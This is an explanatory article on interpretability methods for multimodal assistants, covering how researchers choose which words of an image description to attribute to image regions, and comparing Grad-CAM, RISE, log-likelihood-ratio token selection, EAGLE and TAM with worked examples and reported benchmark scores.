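# Choosing what to explain when a multimodal assistant describes an image

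## How does an assistant write a description, and what does it mean to attribute a word to the image?

A multimodal assistant is a program that takes a picture and a written request and replies in text. Asked to describe a photograph, it writes a sentence or a paragraph. Researchers often study the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families of such models because anyone can download them and inspect their inner workings.

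Attribution is the attempt to work out which parts of an input led to a given output. For images, the usual result is an attribution map, which gives each region a score and is often drawn as a heat map over the image. Each map explains one piece of output, so someone must first choose whether to explain a word, a phrase, a sentence or the whole description.

### From image to visual tokens

Most of these assistants have three parts, which *FlowCut* (2025) lists in order. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, a network trained on text, then writes the reply from the converted vectors and the user's request.

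The converted vectors are the visual tokens. Each one stands for a patch of the image, and they come before the user's text in the language model's input. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of them, in a 24 by 24 grid. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that the model takes images 336 pixels on a side and has a two-layer connector and a 32-layer language model. It also notes that LLaVA's visual tokens stay tied to particular patches because the connector is so simple. A token's score can be mapped back onto the photograph only because of this tie. The tie is approximate, since the encoder has already mixed information between patches. For models that combine several encoders or several resolutions, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, consider it unreliable to match inner features to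 image regions, so they mask the pixels instead.

### Writing one token at a time

For the language model a token is the unit it reads and writes: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each layer the model computes a vector for every token, the token's hidden state. It does this partly by attention, a weighted mixing of information from the tokens up to that point. From the final hidden state at the end of the text it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The model takes the likeliest token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. At step *t*, then, it computes

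```
p(y_t | image, prompt, prefix)
```

where the prefix is the run of answer tokens already written, `y_1` to `y_(t-1)`.

Suppose an assistant describes a photograph as "A brown dog sits beside a red umbrella. The dog is wet." If every word and full stop is one token (real models may split a word like "umbrella"), the description has fourteen tokens. When the model generated "red", the prefix was "A brown dog sits beside a". When it generated the second "dog", the prefix was the whole first sentence plus "The". Both times, the input contained the image and the text the model had already generated from it. As that text gets longer, the share of attention going to the visual tokens tends to fall.

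### The classifier, where the target is obvious

Many of the mapping techniques come from work on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one score for each class in a fixed list. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the score of a single class, before the softmax, and computes how sensitive it is to each value in the network's last convolutional layer. That layer is in effect a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some feature occurs. The method averages the sensitivities across each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a single coarse map (14 by 14 in two of their networks) to lay over the picture. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for the cat class covers the cat but not the dog.

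The target is the output that a map explains, and the target score is the single number that the method traces back to the image. Here the target is the class "cat" and the target score is its logit. A researcher may ask about the class "dog" instead, but the list of classes is short, and the one the network ranked first is the natural default.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) produces a saliency map without access to the network's internals. It covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the target score for each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighting each by its score. One of these maps showed that a classifier had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep because it mistook the black sheep for a cow.

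Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests of a map, which people who work on assistants now use routinely. For the deletion score, the tester removes regions from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures the area under the curve of the target score. A good map makes the target score drop fast, so a lower area is better. For the insertion score, the tester restores regions in the same order to an image emptied of detail and measures the same area, but here higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these tests to comparing the map with boxes drawn by people, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road. A map that shows the road would then be right about the classifier but would score badly against a box drawn around the car.

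Selvaraju and colleagues allow the target, the score traced back to the image, to come from words in a caption, and Petsiuk and colleagues mention using the probability of a captioning model's next word given a partial sentence. The methods therefore carried over to assistants fairly easily, but they did not include a default target.

### Two early tools

*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive program in which a user selects tokens from an assistant's reply and inspects them. The program displays the raw attention between those tokens and the image patches, computes relevancy maps by passing a score backward from the output token through the language model and the vision encoder, and builds a causal graph. In the paper's example, LLaVA answers a question about a man's shirt with "The man's shirt is yellow", and the user wants to know which patches produced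 "yellow". The program takes the 50 visual tokens that "yellow" attended to most, uses the last layer's attention to infer which of them could have influenced the word, and searches outward for a small set whose removal should change it. The program doesn't actually remove these tokens, because the method uses only attention values.

Their case studies are instructive, but each is a single example. When they recoloured the shirt, the answer changed to match. However, LLaVA's answer about whether a garbage truck's door was open or closed depended on how they phrased the question, and the relevancy scores there were higher for the text than for the image. Generating "yellow" is also about as close to classification as text generation gets, because the question and the prefix leave the model little to decide except which colour.

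In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) explicitly treat an answer as a series of classifications, one per word. Their method, LLaVA-CAM, adds the scores of all the answer's tokens and computes the gradient of the sum, much as Grad-CAM does. It then picks out the positions that hold visual tokens and averages the resulting maps over several noisy copies of the image. Because the target is the sum of the token scores, LLaVA-CAM produces one map for the whole answer, although later papers tend to describe it as a token-level method.

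Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, tested LLaVA-CAM on captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for everyday photographs. With the whole sentence as target, LLaVA-CAM scored 0.530 on insertion and 0.532 on deletion. A random ranking would on average score the same on both tests if both blank out regions in the same way, so the maps seem to have ordered the regions no better than chance. Their own method did better (0.597 and 0.455), partly because it searches for regions using nearly the same quantities that the two tests measure.

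In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness of both tools to the techniques they are built on, which assume a single output. The tools applied these techniques to each token separately, although an earlier word can affect the map of a later one.

### "Why did it write this?"

Someone who puts that question about the dog and the umbrella could mean any of these:

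- Why the first "dog"? The prefix is "A brown", which would suit a horse or a sofa equally well. Most of what settles the word presumably comes from the picture.
- Why "red umbrella"? The person asking has one object in mind, but the model made two predictions, and it made the second with "red" already in the prefix.
- Why "red" rather than "blue"? This takes the umbrella for granted. The handle and the ribs are evidence of an umbrella, and they say nothing about its colour.
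- Why the second "dog"? The word is already in the text. A reader who had never seen the photograph might guess it after "The", or might guess "umbrella". Yet the first "dog" is in the text because of the photograph.

Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the question of why the model produced a caption about a cat in a banana tree from the questions of where it found the cat and where it found the bananas.

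### Four decisions

Anyone who attributes a description to an image settles four things, sometimes without stating them.

An explanation can cover one token, a span (a run of consecutive tokens), or the full answer. The formula of Chen and colleagues accepts any set of positions the user selects. *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* (2025) aims to discard visual tokens that the answer does not need, so it computes a relevance map at every step of the answer and averages the maps. Averaging suits that purpose, but in an explanation of the dog description it would give the two full stops as much weight as "dog" and "umbrella".

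For a single token, the target score can be the logit, the probability or the log-probability. These can disagree. The probability of "red" may rise only because the logit of "blue" fell, while the logit of "red" stayed the same. For several tokens, the scores must be combined into one number. Xing and colleagues add log-probabilities, while Chen and colleagues add probabilities. The sum of log-probabilities over a span is easy to interpret because it is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that span after the given prefix. However, it is sensitive to unlikely words. If one token's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the sum of log-probabilities drops a great deal, while a sum of probabilities barely changes.

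Attributing a word to a region of an image depends on the alternative used for comparison. One alternative is a different word, such as "blue" instead of "red". Another is the same image without that region, which requires something to fill the gap. Petsiuk and colleagues found no neutral filler. If a tester restores an oval region to a plain grey canvas, its sharp edges may lead a classifier to report a balloon. Blur avoids those edges, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They chose blur for insertion tests, which restore regions, and a constant colour for deletion tests, which remove them.

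Xing and colleagues compared three substitutes for the whole picture on LLaVA-1.5. On a set of questions about images that a common vision encoder confuses, maps made against a blurred image had an insertion score of 0.811, compared with 0.696 for random noise and 0.644 for a blank. The deletion scores were closer (0.366, 0.381 and 0.407), and on one of their other two question sets noise did slightly better than blur on deletion. Blur looks like a sensible default, though it has a weakness with colour words. Unless the blur is very heavy, a red umbrella leaves a red smudge, so a comparison with the blurred picture will understate how much the word "red" depends on the image.

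**Changing the image can change the earlier words.** If someone paints out the dog and the model describes the picture afresh, it may write "A red umbrella lies on the pavement." The third token is now "umbrella", so there is no probability for "dog" to compare. Li and colleagues think this makes insertion and deletion tests invalid for assistants, and that rerunning the model for every region and every token takes too much computation. They instead judge their own maps by overlap with hand-drawn outlines of objects, which measures whether a map looks right to a person but not whether it is right about the model.

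The usual way to avoid this difficulty is teacher forcing, which feeds the model a fixed answer and reads off the probability it gives each token. Xing and colleagues do this without using the name. They attach the original answer to the question, put in the changed image and run the model. One run is enough because the hidden state at each position depends only on what comes before it, so the model can compute the probabilities of all the answer's tokens at once. Chen and colleagues likewise condition each token on the words originally written before it. Because the answer is fixed, the text can't drift and the objection about vanished tokens no longer applies.

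With teacher forcing, the model may be scoring a text it would never have generated. If the dog is painted out, the model has to score "sits" after "A brown dog" while the image shows only an umbrella. The words stay the same, but the model recomputes their hidden states from the altered image. A researcher can also keep the old hidden states and cut only the link between one token and the image, which is a different experiment. Teacher forcing makes little difference for the first "dog", since only "A brown" precedes it. For the second, the earlier "dog" stays in the prefix after the animal is removed from the image, so the model may still rate "dog" as likely because of the text.

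## Which words in a description depend on the image?

When a model scores a fixed description against an altered picture, some words become much less likely and others hardly change. Averaging over the whole answer dilutes the large changes in the few words that respond to the picture. If blurring the photograph lowers the probability of the first "dog" in the fourteen-token description by 0.80, that drop alone lowers the average by less than 0.06.

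Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 who had created a painting, and it answered "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Given a fully blurred copy, it named Vincent Van Gogh. They then computed the probability of each token in the first answer with each image, and most tokens had nearly the same probability with both. Punctuation and words such as "was" and "by" follow from the grammar. The model also splits the painter's name into several tokens, and after "Leon" the rest ("ardo", "da", "V", "inci") are almost determined. Only the first token of the answer and a few that depended on what the painting looked like became much less probable with the blurred image.

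### A ratio for each token

Xing and colleagues therefore work out which tokens respond to the picture and build the target score from those alone. They run the model over the same answer with the original image and with a blurred one, and subtract the two log-probabilities of each token:

```
LLR_t = log p(y_t | image, prompt, prefix) - log p(y_t | blurred image, prompt, prefix)
```

This is the token's log-likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, a ratio of 0 means that the picture made no difference to the token, and 0.69 means that it doubled the token's probability. A negative ratio means that it made the token less likely. Log-probabilities add up across an answer, so the ratios do too:

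```
LLR(answer) = LLR_1 + LLR_2 + ... + LLR_l
```

A strongly positive token and a strongly negative one can cancel in this sum, which is one reason to look at each token separately. Xing and colleagues keep every token whose ratio exceeds a threshold, except the first token of the answer. Blurring the image often changes that token's probability a great deal, but they attribute this to its effect on how the rest of the sentence is phrased. In the painting example, the model began with "Yes" when it could see the picture and "The" when it could not, which is largely a difference in phrasing.

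Excluding the first token suits full sentences but would be a mistake for a yes-or-no question, where the first token is the answer. Chen and colleagues attribute that token when they study wrong answers about whether an object is present.

The target score is the sum of the selected tokens' log-probabilities:

```
f = sum of log p(y_t | image, prompt, prefix) over the selected tokens
```

The mapping method then looks for a mask over the image such that blurring the highlighted pixels lowers `f` and restoring them raises it again. The formula for `f` has no blurred-image term, because adding one would shift `f` by the same amount for every mask and leave the map unchanged.

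Suppose the model gave four tokens of the dog description the probabilities below. The numbers are invented.

| Token | With the image | With the image blurred | Log-likelihood ratio | Above a threshold of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first "dog" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.83 | yes |
| "beside" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | no |
| "red" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 | yes |
| second "dog" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | no |

The target score is the sum of the log probabilities of the first "dog" and "red". It is about -0.67 with the photograph (ln 0.85 + ln 0.60) and about -5.30 with the blurred copy. The score leaves out the second "dog", even though it has the highest probability of the four, because the prefix already contains the word.

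"Beside" is harder to classify. It states a spatial relation that a reader could check only against the photograph, but its ratio can be low because a blurred picture may still show two shapes next to each other, and the model could have written "near" or "by" instead. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would include "beside", and raising it to 2 would exclude "red". Xing and colleagues do not publish the threshold they used.

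### How often answers survive blurring

Xing and colleagues also used the ratio to test whether models need the image at all. They measured how far the probability of each answer fell when they blurred the image in three sets of visual questions: MMVP (300 questions on images that a common vision encoder confuses), MMStar (1,500 questions) and CV-Bench (2,638 questions).

On MMVP, 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability. The share was 16.3% for LLaVA-OneVision, which processes the image at several resolutions, and 3.3% for Cambrian, which combines several vision encoders. On MMStar, the shares were 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and 4.2% for Cambrian. Most answers depended heavily on the image. Roughly nine in ten of Cambrian's answers lost more than 70% of their probability on every set, compared with about 58% of LLaVA-1.5's on MMVP.

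These figures depend on the length of the answer. A 70% fall corresponds to a total log ratio of about 1.2, which can be the sum of many small ones. If twenty tokens each lose 6% of their probability, their joint probability falls by 71%. A long answer can therefore look dependent on the image even if no single word depends on it much. Some of the gap between models may come from how much they write.

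For their map experiments, Xing and colleagues kept only questions on which all the models showed a clear difference between the real and the blurred image, which left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. On the remaining MMStar questions, their maps for LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.953 on insertion and 0.292 on deletion. The best of the older methods, IIA (iterated integrated attributions), scored 0.870 and 0.333, and Grad-CAM scored 0.372 and 0.689. Their method came first for every model and question set they tested, although its search, like that of Chen and colleagues, gives it an advantage on these tests. The results apply only to answers that need the image. They acknowledge that when the real and blurred images give similar scores, there is little difference to guide the search.

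### What kinds of word respond

Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) have measured the same thing for a different reason. They want to concentrate the training on the words that depend on the picture. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without the image:

```
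KL_t = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

Here `p` is the distribution with the image and `q` is the distribution without it. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio over all the words the model might have written, weighted by each word's probability under `p`. It is never negative.

Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *PEAR* (2026) estimate the divergence from the written token alone. The estimate is the token's log-likelihood ratio plus `q/p - 1`. For the invented numbers above, it is 1.89 for the first "dog", 0.96 for "red", 0.04 for "beside" and almost zero for the second "dog". The order is the same, but "red" now falls just below a threshold of 1, so a threshold chosen for one measure cannot be reused for the other.

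In these studies, a small share of tokens accounts for most of the dependence on the image. On geometry problems, *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) attributes 74.1% of the total dependence to 3.2% of the tokens in the models' reasoning. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similarly uneven distribution on mathematics problems that need a diagram, with numbers and geometric terms prominent among the tokens that depended most on the image. The share of image-dependent words is probably larger in a description than in a worked solution, which contains long stretches of deduction from facts already stated.

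Ye and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for descriptions. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe 5,000 everyday photographs in detail and compared the objects it named with human annotations. On average, the names of objects in the photographs depended more on the image than the names of objects the model made up. Ye and colleagues conclude that invented objects come largely from habits of language.

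The finding is an average, and the ratio doesn't show whether a word is correct. Chen and colleagues traced LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard to a surfboard in the picture, so a wrong word can still depend heavily on the image.

### Probabilities that rise and then fall

Chen and colleagues, who named their method EAGLE, think that comparing the full image with no image is an unreliable way to find visually relevant words, because a word's probability may rise as some regions of the image are restored and then fall as the rest are added. In another invented example, a word has a probability of 0.30 without the image, 0.80 with a third of it visible and 0.32 with all of it. Its log-likelihood ratio is 0.06, so a threshold would exclude the word, although the image clearly affects it. If a word doesn't depend on the image, its probability should stay the same however the image is changed.

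Their influence score uses the whole curve. EAGLE first searches for an order of regions, from the most to the least important for the chosen tokens. It then reveals the regions in that order, notes the token's probability at each step and adds up how far each value lies above the lowest one:

```
influence_t = sum over steps r of [ p_r(y_t) - lowest p(y_t) at any step ]
```

A flat curve scores zero, and a high score suggests that the token depends on the picture more than on the text.

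The printed formula and the pseudocode in the paper's supplement can give different scores. The pseudocode adds up how far each value lies below the highest one. A word whose probability over four steps is 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 scores 2.4 with the printed formula and 0.8 with the pseudocode, while a word at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 scores 0.8 and 2.4 respectively. The sum also starts with one region already visible, so if that region alone makes a word likely and the others change nothing, the word scores zero even though it depends entirely on the picture.

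The objection is sound, but the search probably exaggerates the effect. EAGLE chooses early regions because they raise the word's probability, so regions that lower it tend to come last, and this order would make the probability rise and then fall. The log-likelihood ratio also measures whether the image as a whole supports a word, while the influence score measures whether parts of the image can change the word's probability.

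In their own evaluation, Chen and colleagues still compare the full image with no image. They report separate results for "sensitive" tokens, whose score changes by more than 0.2 when they mask the entire image. They call these scores logits, but the reported values lie between 0 and 1 and the formulas use probabilities, so the 0.2 threshold presumably applies to a change in probability. On the dog description, this threshold selects the same two tokens as a log-likelihood ratio above 1, since the first "dog" loses 0.80 and "red" loses 0.50.

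The rules disagree on other words. If the model had written "spaniel" with a probability of 0.15, against 0.001 without the image, the log ratio would be 5.0. The sensitive-token rule would still ignore the word, which came almost entirely from the image, because its probability changed by less than 0.2. A full stop whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70 without the image counts as sensitive, although its log ratio is only 0.31.

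### Choosing a baseline and a cut-off

Researchers also disagree about what to put in place of the image. Blur remains common. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, blurs regions of the image, has the model re-encode the altered image at each step and keeps the written tokens fixed. Ye and colleagues instead block attention to the visual tokens but leave them in the input. They warn that deleting the tokens would shift the position of every later word, which could change the model's probabilities for reasons unrelated to the image.

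Other baselines leave part of the image intact. Huang and colleagues divide it into small squares and black out each one with a probability of one half. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) masks 60% of the patches. A large dog may well be recognisable from half its patches, while a word on a small sign may not be, so partial masking should lower the scores of words for big, obvious things. Because the blacked-out squares are chosen at random, a borderline word might pass the cut-off on one run and miss it on the next.

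Huang and colleagues tested four baselines by training a model with each. Average accuracy over eight sets of problems was 57.5% with blackened squares, 56.5% with noise, 56.4% with blur and 56.4% with a plain grey image. This suggests the choice of baseline matters little for training. The result is weak evidence about attribution, because the researchers compared the trained models' accuracy, not the tokens each baseline selected.

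They also select a fixed share of tokens, the top 40% in each answer. That would be five or six tokens for the dog description, and the rule would select just as many from an equally long answer that ignored the photograph. A fixed threshold may select none from such an answer, which is more useful to someone who wants a map of which words depend on the picture.

### Do EAGLE's maps need any selection?

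Chen and colleagues claim that words the model could have guessed don't affect EAGLE's maps, so there is no need to select tokens first. This is correct for a token whose probability never changes, because EAGLE ranks regions by how much they change a sum of probabilities, and such a token adds the same amount to every sum. The same argument applies to the log-probabilities that Xing and colleagues add up.

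In practice, though, the scores of grammar words do change slightly when part of the image is removed, and these small changes add up. Suppose that removing a patch of background lowers the scores of twelve grammar words by 0.05 each, while removing the umbrella lowers only the score of "red", by 0.50. The totals are 0.60 and 0.50, so the background would rank above the umbrella.

A direct test of whether guessable words distort the maps would make one map from all the tokens and another from the selected ones, then score both on the selected tokens. Chen and colleagues report none. They do show that EAGLE's lead over rival methods grows on sensitive tokens. For LLaVA-1.5's captions, its insertion score was 12.7% above the best rival on all tokens and 29.6% above on sensitive ones. So the guessable words dilute the scores, but these results don't show whether they also distort the maps. The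 prompt also asked for a single sentence of at most 20 words, so small movements had few words over which to add up.

Xing and colleagues come closer with their own search, in which they replaced the selected tokens with the whole sentence. On MMVP, insertion fell from 0.811 to 0.784 and deletion worsened from 0.366 to 0.403. On MMStar, insertion fell from 0.953 to 0.906 while deletion improved slightly, and on CV-Bench the scores barely changed. Picking keywords with an off-the-shelf tagger, which uses only the text, worked as well on MMVP as picking them by the ratio, but clearly worse on CV-Bench insertion (0.899 against 0.965). The paper does not specify which tokens were scored in each comparison, so part of these differences may come from a change in what the tests measured.

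Selection seems to bring a modest gain on short answers and requires one extra run of the model. The gain could well be larger for paragraph-long descriptions, which have many more words that the model can guess.

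## What does a map for a single token show?

Suppose a researcher has chosen one word to explain, the first "dog" in the fourteen-token description. The map that takes the least computation reuses vectors that the model computed while writing, so it needs no altered images and no second run of the model. Li and colleagues start from this map and try to clean it up with their method, TAM (Token Activation Map).

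A language model stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary. To get the logit of "dog", it takes the final hidden state at the end of the text and computes its dot product with the vector for "dog": it multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. A researcher can do the same multiplication with the final hidden state of a visual token. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. It gives every patch a score:

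```
map_dog(patch) = max(0, h_patch · w_dog)
```

Here `h_patch` is the final hidden state of the visual token and `w_dog` is the vocabulary vector for "dog". A high score means that the model would give "dog" a high logit if it had to predict the next word right after that patch.

### One map for both dogs

The formula has no term for the word's position in the answer. The vocabulary vector depends only on the word. A patch's hidden state depends only on the image and any text before it, so nothing the model writes afterwards can change that state.

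The raw map for the second "dog" is therefore identical to the map for the first. In the previous section's invented example, the log-likelihood ratio was high for the first "dog" and almost zero for the second, but the raw map cannot show that difference. If the request also comes after the image in the prompt, the map stays the same whatever the user asks. A researcher could even make a map for "giraffe", a word the model never wrote.

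The final hidden states of the visual tokens also have no effect on the answer. No later layer takes them as input. The model uses the final state at a position only to predict the next token, and it ignores those predictions for patches. Replacing the final states of all the patches with zeros would therefore leave the description unchanged. Any information from the picture that contributed to the word "dog" came from visual states in earlier layers, which presumably resemble the final ones.

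The map shows which patches match the word "dog", but not why the model wrote "dog" at that point. When Qwen2-VL-2B replied that it didn't know how fast a pictured vehicle could go, Li and colleagues found that the map highlighted the train, and they concluded that the model had recognised the train but didn't know its top speed. In another case, the user asked for a type of plant, the model answered "living wall", and the map highlighted the wall. Such cases suggest where a mistake arose, but they don't establish that the patches caused the words.

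### The plate and the fork

In one example from Li and colleagues, the raw map for "fork" also covers much of the plate. They attribute this to interference from the context, because "plate" is already in the text when the model writes "fork" and its activations carry over into the later word's map. To check whether the problem is general, they paired words at random and compared the similarity of the words with the distance between their maps. Related words had somewhat more similar maps, with a correlation of -0.16 for random pairs and -0.36 when they paired each word with its most closely related one.

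The explanation doesn't fit their own formula, however, because the raw map for "fork" would be the same if the caption had never mentioned a plate. The overlap must come from the way the model represents patches and words. A patch that shows part of a plate on a dining table probably scores well for "fork" because the model associates plates with forks.

Subtracting the "plate" map may still be a good remedy, but the result then depends on word order. If the caption mentions the plate first, TAM removes the plate from the map for "fork". If it mentions the fork first, the map for "fork" keeps the patch of plate, and the map for "plate" loses some of the fork.

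### How TAM subtracts the context

TAM first computes a raw map for every earlier token in the prompt and the answer. It then estimates each token's relevance to the word being explained, here "fork", by taking the dot product of the token's final hidden state with the vector for "fork" and setting negative values to zero. The model uses a text token's final state to predict the next token, so this measures how highly the model scored "fork" as the next token at that point.

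The relevances serve as weights in an average of the earlier maps, which is the estimate of what the context contributes:

```
context_map = sum over earlier tokens k of ( r_k / sum of all r ) × map_k
```

TAM sets an earlier token's relevance to zero if that token is identical to the one being explained. Otherwise, the first "dog" in a description would remove the dog from the map for the second "dog".

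Next, TAM chooses a scale `s` for the context map so that the scaled map comes as close as possible to the word's raw map, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. Li and colleagues use a general-purpose optimiser for this, though the problem has a simple exact solution:

```
s = sum over patches of (map × context_map) / sum over patches of (context_map × context_map)
```

In an invented example, an image has four patches, two on the plate, one on the fork and one on the tablecloth. Their scores are 4, 4, 8 and 0 in the raw map for "fork" and 8, 8, 2 and 0 in the context map, which comes mostly from "plate". Multiplying the context map by 80/132, or about 0.61, and subtracting it from the raw map leaves about -0.8, -0.8, 6.8 and 0. TAM then removes the negative values, so only the fork patch has a positive score.

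The last component reduces noise, since raw maps contain isolated bright patches that correspond to nothing in particular. A rank Gaussian filter moves a window of three by three patches across the map, sorts the nine scores and replaces the centre score with their weighted average. The median gets the largest weight, and the weights fall off on either side along a bell curve. The curve widens when the scores in the window vary a lot relative to their mean.

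For a lone score of 9 among eight zeros, a plain average gives 1 and a median filter gives 0. The rank Gaussian filter gives about 0.5 if its weights are normalized to add up to one, a step that is missing from the printed formula. TAM applies the filter after the subtraction, then sets negative values to zero.

### What the subtraction improved

To measure how well maps match object outlines, Li and colleagues first split each map into highlighted and background patches with an automatic threshold. For a word that names an object, Obj-IoU is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. For function words such as "and" or "the", they treat an empty map as correct, so Func-IoU is the share of the map below a threshold taken from the nouns in the same caption. A blank map therefore scores 100% on Func-IoU, and one attention-based method reached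 96.5% that way, with an Obj-IoU of 5.74%. F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it stays low if either is low.

They tested seven models from the Qwen2-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 families on captions of one sentence (COCO Caption, 5,000 images), two sentences (GranDf, 1,000 images) and three sentences (OpenPSG, 3,176 images). These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, in per cent:

| Dataset | Obj-IoU, raw map | Obj-IoU, TAM | Func-IoU, raw map | Func-IoU, TAM | F1-IoU, raw map | F1-IoU, TAM |
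|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Caption | 21.23 | 27.37 | 51.93 | 68.44 | 30.14 | 39.10 |
| GranDf | 17.85 | 18.65 | 62.15 | 88.97 | 27.74 | 30.83 |
| OpenPSG | 22.93 | 26.26 | 48.57 | 92.99 | 31.15 | 40.95 |

Across the seven models, F1-IoU on COCO Caption rose by 5.45 to 11.01 points. Most of the improvement was in function words. On GranDf, the overlap with objects hardly changed.

Their ablation, which switches the components on one at a time, supports the same conclusion. On COCO Caption, subtraction alone raised Func-IoU from 51.93% to 69.03% but Obj-IoU only from 21.23% to 22.41%. The filter alone raised Obj-IoU more, to 24.82%, but lowered Func-IoU to 43.34%. Adding subtraction to the filter raised Obj-IoU by another 2.55 points. The relevance weights, the most elaborate part of the method, did not contribute to that gain. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of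 the earlier maps gave a slightly higher Obj-IoU of 27.84%, although Func-IoU fell to 49.85%.

They also ran what they call a placebo test, replacing a word's map with that of a random earlier word, and Obj-IoU dropped to 6.2%. The test confirms that maps differ from word to word, but raw maps do too, so it provides little evidence about whether the subtraction isolates a causal contribution.

### When two words rightly share a region

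"Brown" and "dog" refer to the same animal, so their maps should cover the same patches. Suppose "brown" is the only word in the context and scores 3 on each of two dog patches, while "dog" scores 6 on both. The best-fitting scale for the "brown" map is 2, so subtracting the scaled map leaves zero everywhere. The map for "dog" is then blank because the caption had already described the animal.

With real captions, the context map averages many words, so the loss is partial. Some loss still comes from the least-squares step itself. At the best-fitting scale, the remainders after subtraction sum to zero when each patch is weighted by its context score. If some patches that the context map covers have positive remainders, others must have negative ones, which TAM discards. The more closely the token's map matches the context map, the more the subtraction removes.

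TAM's weights probably make this worse for adjectives that come just before a noun. The model predicted "dog" from the hidden state at "brown", so "brown" should rank among the most relevant earlier words. The exemption for repeated words does not help here. As printed, it also covers only identical tokens, so it would not apply to "animal" or "puppy" in a later sentence about the same dog.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, keep the scaling and the subtraction but reverse the weights. They call the idea activation ranking correlation in the first version of the paper and predictive context residualization in a 2026 revision. For each earlier token, they rank the 50 most likely next tokens at that point in the text and compare the ranking with the one at the current point. They measure agreement with rank-biased overlap,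 which counts the top places most. If the overlap is `r`, the earlier token's map gets a weight proportional to `1 - r`.

Earlier words whose predictions resemble the current ones therefore get the least weight, whereas TAM would give many of them the most. Using ranks also helps when a related word has a low logit. When the model writes "traffic", for example, the logit of "light" may be low even though "light" is among the top 50 candidates, so TAM could underrate the connection between the two words.

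The first version of the paper compares the new subtraction directly with TAM on Qwen2-VL-2B and COCO Caption, using the same filter for both methods. Func-IoU rose from 68.44% with TAM to 91.43% with the new subtraction, while Obj-IoU fell from 27.37% to 27.07%, so the reversed weights did not recover more of the objects. The change in weights may not explain the whole gain on function words, because the new context map also includes a map for the vocabulary token that scores lowest over the image.

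Overlap with objects improved to 29.35% when Liang and colleagues also averaged maps over copies of the image at several sizes, which shifts the patch boundaries. Their figures for LLaVA-1.5 7B need more caution because the row for a plain average of earlier maps has the same three numbers that another table gives for TAM. This looks like a copying error.

According to the revision, the full method takes 1.93 seconds per sample on Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 1.61 for TAM. The revision also acknowledges that the context map may contain useful evidence when an earlier word and the current one share part of the image. In a check on object words, the maps kept 42.28% of the evidence inside the objects' outlines. A map can still be good after losing more than half of the score there if the score elsewhere falls further, as the overlap figures suggest it often does. But for a researcher who wants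 to know how much the umbrella contributed to "red", the remaining score is hard to interpret because it depends on what else the caption mentioned.

### A test by other researchers

Chen and colleagues compared TAM with their own method, EAGLE, on words that name objects in captions of COCO images. They are independent of the group behind TAM, but they had a stake in the result, and Chen is also an author of the paper by Liang and colleagues. One of their tests, the pointing game, checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside the box annotators drew around the object. The table also includes the mask-based method of Xing and colleagues from the previous section.

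| Model | TAM | Xing and colleagues | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

EAGLE's search doesn't use the boxes, so the pointing game is a fairer comparison than the insertion and deletion tests, though it shares the limitation of all tests against human annotation. On LLaVA-1.5, TAM also did badly on insertion (0.386) and deletion (0.416), no better than a random ranking should do. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it scored 0.577 on insertion and 0.317 on deletion, beating the method of Xing and colleagues on both, but EAGLE did much better, at 0.811 and 0.213.

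Chen and colleagues conclude that TAM works only on stronger models, because it relies on activations and doesn't test what happens when part of the image is missing. They don't state how many words they tested, but it was probably about 77, since all the LLaVA-1.5 accuracies match whole numbers of hits out of 77. Even in a sample that small, a gap between 14 and 62 hits is far too wide to be chance.

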